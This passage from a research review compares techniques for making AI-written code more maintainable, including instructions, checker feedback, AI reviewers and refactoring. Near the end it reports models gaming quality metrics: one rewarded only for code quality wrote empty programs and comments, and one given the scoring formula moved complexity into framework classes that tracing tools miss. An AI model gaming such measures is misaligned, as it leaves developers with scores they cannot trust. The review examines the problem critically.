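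Together, the CodeThread and SonarSource results suggest that, for a single change, agents cope fairly well with untidy code but can fail when a function does something slightly different from what they or the tests expect. Trivedi and Schmitt changed the structure of the code without changing its behaviour, and agents succeeded as often as before. Patel and colleagues kept most of the structure but let small details of behaviour vary, and success fell slightly. Neither experiment changed the overall arrangement of classes, and Claude Code's higher token use on tasks spanning several modules suggests that structure matters more when a change affects more of the code.

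We don't know whether people are affected in the same way. Nobody has given human developers clean and messy copies of the same program and measured how often they return to a file they have already edited, which would be the closest equivalent to the SonarSource result. People may have more trouble with long methods and scattered logic, because they can't reread thousands of lines in seconds.

The maintainers' rules in FrontierCode are predictions about how hard code will be to change later. Researchers could test them by asking both people and agents to build on working changes, some of which passed the blockers and some of which failed. If the rejected code took longer to extend or failed more often, the maintainers' judgement would be a better guide to maintainability than the static metrics in CodeThread, which could not predict the outcome.

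## Whether instructions, review and refactoring narrow the gap

The structure of AI-written code depends partly on what people ask for. In the Kalah study, adding one line of design advice increased GPT-5.4's typical program from four classes to six. In SlopCodeBench, better prompts led agents to write cleaner code at first but rarely slowed its later decline. Researchers have proposed hundreds of other techniques for improving model-written code, and most report an improvement.

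### What 628 studies measured

*Beyond Passing Tests*, an October 2026 review by Prashank Kadam of the company Cerby, covers 628 studies of techniques meant to make AI-written code more maintainable, faster or more secure. Claude Opus 5.5 did most of the screening and data extraction, and Kadam reviewed its decisions. A second person rechecked a sample and disagreed with about a fifth of the judgements on whether a result had improved, so the review's counts are approximate.

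Techniques improved the quality they targeted in 76% of the results. But only 130 studies targeted maintainability or readability, and only 70 of the 628 measured any quality besides their target. Where the target improved, 29% of the results omitted the effect on correctness. The studies also tended to test techniques that call the model several times against a single attempt, which is an easy baseline to beat.

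### Four attempts instead of one

Having a model write, criticize and revise a function takes several calls. A programmer could instead use those calls to generate separate attempts and keep the best one. Kadam therefore re-tested nine techniques against this alternative, called best-of-n. This method discards attempts that fail the task's example tests, then picks the remaining one with the fewest warnings from code checkers, weighted by severity.

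The nine techniques came from most of the main families in the review, such as prompting, feedback from tools, AI reviewers and extra training. The models were Claude Opus 5.5 and three open-weight models (gpt-oss-120b and two versions of Google's Gemma 4). To measure maintainability, Kadam counted SonarQube issues, calculated cognitive complexity and had an AI judge score the code from 1 to 5. People also rated a sample, and their ratings broadly agreed with the judge's.

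These are the results for Claude Opus 5.5. Every row except the first used four calls. In DeepSWE, a benchmark of programming tasks in whole repositories, a call is one complete agent run.

| | Issues per 1,000 lines | Cognitive complexity per function | Judge's score | DeepSWE tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 21.4 | 7.68 | 4.30 | 75% |
| Quality instruction | 20.0 | 7.53 | 4.42 | 72% |
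| Code checker feedback | 7.8 | 7.75 | 4.53 | 66% |
| AI reviewer | 17.8 | 7.01 | 4.47 | 77% |
| Best of four | 15.3 | 7.26 | 4.73 | 72% |

All four techniques left fewer issues than a single attempt, but only code checker feedback left fewer than best of four. Best of four has an advantage on this measure because it uses warnings to choose among attempts. On complexity, the judge's score and two security tests, it still did at least as well as the quality instruction in all 16 comparisons across the four models, and at least as well as the AI reviewer in 13 of them.

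Kadam then ran 66 published techniques on Gemma 4 31B. He chose up to ten per family, half of them the most cited and half recent ones with the largest reported gains, and excluded any that had reported a loss of correctness. Of the 66, 51 had higher raw scores than a single attempt. Only one beat best-of-n by more than the margin of error, about what chance would produce in 66 comparisons, and 22 did worse. Techniques that use several agents typically needed about eight model calls per task.

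Choosing a stronger model may help as much as any of these techniques. Across 13 models, SonarQube found fewer issues in code from those that solved more contest problems. The correlation was −0.96, although three much weaker models probably account for part of it.

The re-test doesn't measure coupling, cohesion or inheritance, and most of its maintainability tasks are short. It can show whether a technique improves a function, but not whether it improves class design, for example by adding a `House` class to Kalah.

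### Design instructions

With a single call, a general instruction to write good code added 4 to 7 issues per 1,000 lines on all four models, and the solutions were 9% to 14% longer. The small improvement in the table comes from choosing among four attempts, which that row did in the same way as best of four.

This is consistent with the Kalah result. Kadam's tasks already specified a particular quality, such as clear names or short functions, so a general instruction could add little. The plainest Kalah prompt contained no instructions about design, and the models had to structure a whole program.

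Models can follow a more specific instruction closely. *Strategies for Guiding LLMs to Use Software Design Patterns* (2026) tests 13 models on the Singleton pattern, which allows a program to create only one object of a class. Llama 3.3 used the pattern in all 164 Java tasks when given instructions. Qwen 3 8B used it in 99% when an automatic check reported whether each attempt had followed the pattern. But a program can easily check for a Singleton, and few short tasks need one. Deciding which classes a program should have is harder, and someone writing a prompt can only ask for the classes they have thought of.

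Sagenschneider (2026), in *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both*, tested instructions on a growing program. Claude Opus 4.8 made 60 successive changes to a demonstration application for a veterinary clinic, each adding or revising a rule for registering a pet owner. He ran this sequence ten times under each of five conditions. The table shows averages over the last 12 changes for a version built with Spring, a common Java framework. Erosion, a measure from SlopCodeBench, is the share of complexity mass in very complex functions.

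| | Total WMC | Erosion | Passed all tests so far | Cost per change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change request only | 762 | 0.087 | 27% | $1.64 |
| Request for well-structured code | 826 | 0.048 | 11% | $2.01 |
| Automatic quality check | 761 | 0.044 | 31% | $1.68 |
| Scoring formula in the prompt | 750 | 0.008 | 3% | $1.51 |
| AI review | 782 | 0.042 | 3% | $2.08 |

Total complexity hardly changed, but it was distributed differently. When the prompt contained the formula that Sagenschneider used to score structure, the most complex file's share of the program's complexity fell from 20% to 8%. The plain request for well-structured code about halved average erosion, but this estimate is rough because erosion varied so much between runs.

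Pass rates were low because the agent often broke an earlier rule while adding a new one, and the broken rule then kept failing. At least 98% of new rules passed their own tests under every condition. Three of the ten runs with the request alone never passed every test during the last 12 changes, compared with eight of the ten with the formula. The difference is worrying, but ten runs per condition are too few to rule out chance.

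The framework also limited the effect of instructions. Sagenschneider tested a second version built with OfficeFloor, the framework he maintains, which makes each rule a separate function and links the functions through a configuration file. The complexity was already spread out in this version, and neither the prompts nor the quality check changed it much. However, he tested only one application per framework, and his metrics don't cover the configuration file, which contains some of the design.

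### Feedback from a code checker

Kadam's feedback loop gives the model up to three warnings at a time, with security problems first. The model revises its code, and the loop keeps the revision only if the example tests still pass and the number of warnings falls.

This removed 61% to 64% of the SonarQube issues on every model. The other measures improved much less. Compared with best of four, complexity was lower on one model, higher on another and about the same on the other two. The AI judge scored the code lower than best of four on all four models, and the human raters saw no clear difference.

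The effect on correctness is uncertain. On HumanEval+, an older benchmark of short functions, the loop solved 5 to 10 percentage points fewer tasks than a single attempt on three of the models, even though every revision had passed the example tests. The loop caused no significant loss on recent contest problems that none of the models could have seen in training, but Claude Opus 5.5 solved significantly fewer DeepSWE tasks, 66% instead of 75%.

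A code checker can only report patterns it has rules for. For example, it can report that a Kalah program has only one class, or that a single method handles a whole turn, only if it has rules for those patterns.

```java
class Kalah {
    int[] pits = new int[14];

    void playTurn(String input) {
        // read and check the move: 5 conditions
        // sow and capture: 7 conditions
        // print the board: 3 conditions
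    }
}
```

The method has a complexity of 16, so a checker with a limit of 10 reports it. The model responds by splitting it.

```java
class Kalah {
    int[] pits = new int[14];

    void playTurn(String input) {
        int house = readMove(input);
        sowAndCapture(house);
        printBoard();
    }

    int readMove(String input) { /* 5 conditions */ }
    void sowAndCapture(int house) { /* 7 conditions */ }
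    void printBoard() { /* 3 conditions */ }
}
```

The warning is gone and the program is easier to read, but one class still does everything. A programmer could put the sowing in a `Board` class and the reading and printing in a `Console` class, leaving `playTurn` in a small `Game` class.

| | One long method | Split method | Three classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Most complex method | 16 | 8 | 8 |
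| Total WMC | 16 | 19 | 19 |
| Largest class's share of WMC | 100% | 100% | 53% |

The checker gives the last two designs the same result, so fixing its warnings does not require a model to go beyond the first of those designs. If the players then want a graphical display, a programmer with the three-class design can replace `Console` without changing the rules. In the one-class design, the display and the rules share a file, and the printing code probably still relies on positions 6 and 13 being the stores.

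A checker that measures larger structures can do more. Sagenschneider's automatic quality check graded each change and, when the grade was poor, pointed the agent to the problem and prompted one round of refactoring. Only 195 of 1,200 changes triggered this prompt. In the Spring version, average erosion halved at an extra cost of four cents per change, and the check was the only intervention that didn't lower the pass rate. In the OfficeFloor version, however, the pass rate fell from 33% to 17%.

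### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer can notice problems that a checker has no rule for, such as a class with two unrelated jobs. In Kadam's re-test, a second copy of the model criticized the code and the first revised it. This lowered complexity more than best of four did on two of the four models, but left more SonarQube issues on all four.

Adding more AI roles can also make code worse. *How Generation Architecture Shapes Code Complexity in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compares several combinations of analyst, coder, tester and debugger on short Python tasks. Some combinations produced code that was 50% to 130% more complex than the others' without passing more tests. The analyst and a tester that didn't run the code added complexity, while a debugger that did run it kept the code simple. A reviewer that reads code without running it may keep suggesting unnecessary checks and structure.

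The reviewer in Sagenschneider's experiment saw the request and the changed code, but not the tests. The reviewer had opposite effects on the two versions. Average erosion fell in the Spring version. In the OfficeFloor version, the reviewer brought related functions together, and the most complex file's share of complexity rose from 9% to 14%, a larger shift than any instruction had produced in that version. Both changes might be sensible, since code can be too scattered as well as too concentrated, but the study can't show whether the reviewer chose well. Pass rates fell in both versions, so reviewing the structure of each change did not protect the earlier rules.

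### Refactoring as a separate step

Checkers and reviewers usually respond to new code, while a separate refactoring pass can reorganize code that has accumulated over months. *The Economic Benefit of Refactoring* (2026), by a developer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, measures what such a pass saves. Agents had written the developer's entire application, about 150,000 lines, and put all of its database code in one file of 17,155 lines.

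Claude refactored the file in steps. After each step, a fresh agent made the same test change, adding a way for users to watch an item. The developer recorded the tokens the agent used and threw the change away, so no agent could learn from an earlier attempt.

| Stage | Lines of database code | Largest file | Input tokens for the test change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before refactoring | 17,155 | 17,155 | 159,564 |
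| After removing repetition | 16,469 | 16,469 | 171,251 |
| After moving some parts to new files | 16,553 | 7,225 | 107,205 |
| After splitting the rest by subject | 16,608 | 3,695 | 27,360 |

Input tokens fell by 83%, although the amount of code hardly changed. The agent could now find the few files it needed and skip the rest. Removing repetition saved nothing by itself, though the developer thinks it prepared the code for the later split. That step also removed only 686 lines instead of the planned 2,500 or so.

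The whole exercise used at most five million tokens. At 132,204 tokens saved per change, the savings would match that within 38 similar changes, ignoring the higher price of output tokens. But this result comes from one developer's application and one test change, which followed an existing pattern and so suited the new layout. The agents estimated their own token use from character counts. The test change also took longer after the refactoring, 454 seconds instead of 342, which the developer attributes partly to an oversized build cache.

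The saving was far larger than the 7% that Trivedi and Schmitt measured for code with fewer SonarQube issues. The two experiments differ too much to compare directly, but it makes sense that splitting an enormous file by subject would help an agent more than fixing a list of warnings.

Claude did not find this solution by itself. The developer's normal workflow already included a refactoring step, but the file had kept growing anyway. Even with a plan, Claude skipped the most valuable split until the developer noticed. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites a benchmark of Java refactorings in which an agent succeeded on only 39% of the refactorings that combined several changes. For now, a person may still need to decide where to split the code.

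### Better scores without better design

Every automatic remedy needs a measure of code quality, and a model can score better on that measure without improving the design. In one training experiment that Kadam cites, researchers rewarded a model only for code quality, and it learned to write empty programs and comments. In another study, code that did practically nothing received a perfect Maintainability Index and had no code smells.

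Tests rule out empty programs but not subtler problems. When Sagenschneider put his scoring formula in the prompt, the Spring version's erosion almost disappeared, but the average number of classes that Spring runs automatically, such as filters that inspect every request, rose from 3 to 11. No ordinary method call leads to these classes, so a tool that traces calls misses their complexity. A programmer trying to find out why the application rejected an input might miss it too.

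One protection is to judge the result with a measure that the technique didn't use. Kadam did this and found that removing most of the warnings did little to reduce complexity or improve the judge's score. A stronger test is to change the code afterwards. Kadam cites a study in which programs written by teams of AI agents had a high Maintainability Index but failed more often once the requirements changed.

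In Sagenschneider's experiment, OfficeFloor spread complexity more evenly than Spring, but changes to the OfficeFloor version cost 15 cents more on average and took 48 seconds longer. A fresh agent that read the finished code also recovered slightly fewer rules from the OfficeFloor version. Claude has probably seen much more Spring code in training, which could explain the difference, and the experiment can't separate the effect of a framework's familiarity from that of its structure. Within Spring, the agent recovered the most rules from the least eroded code (69%), compared with 64% from the code written from change requests alone.
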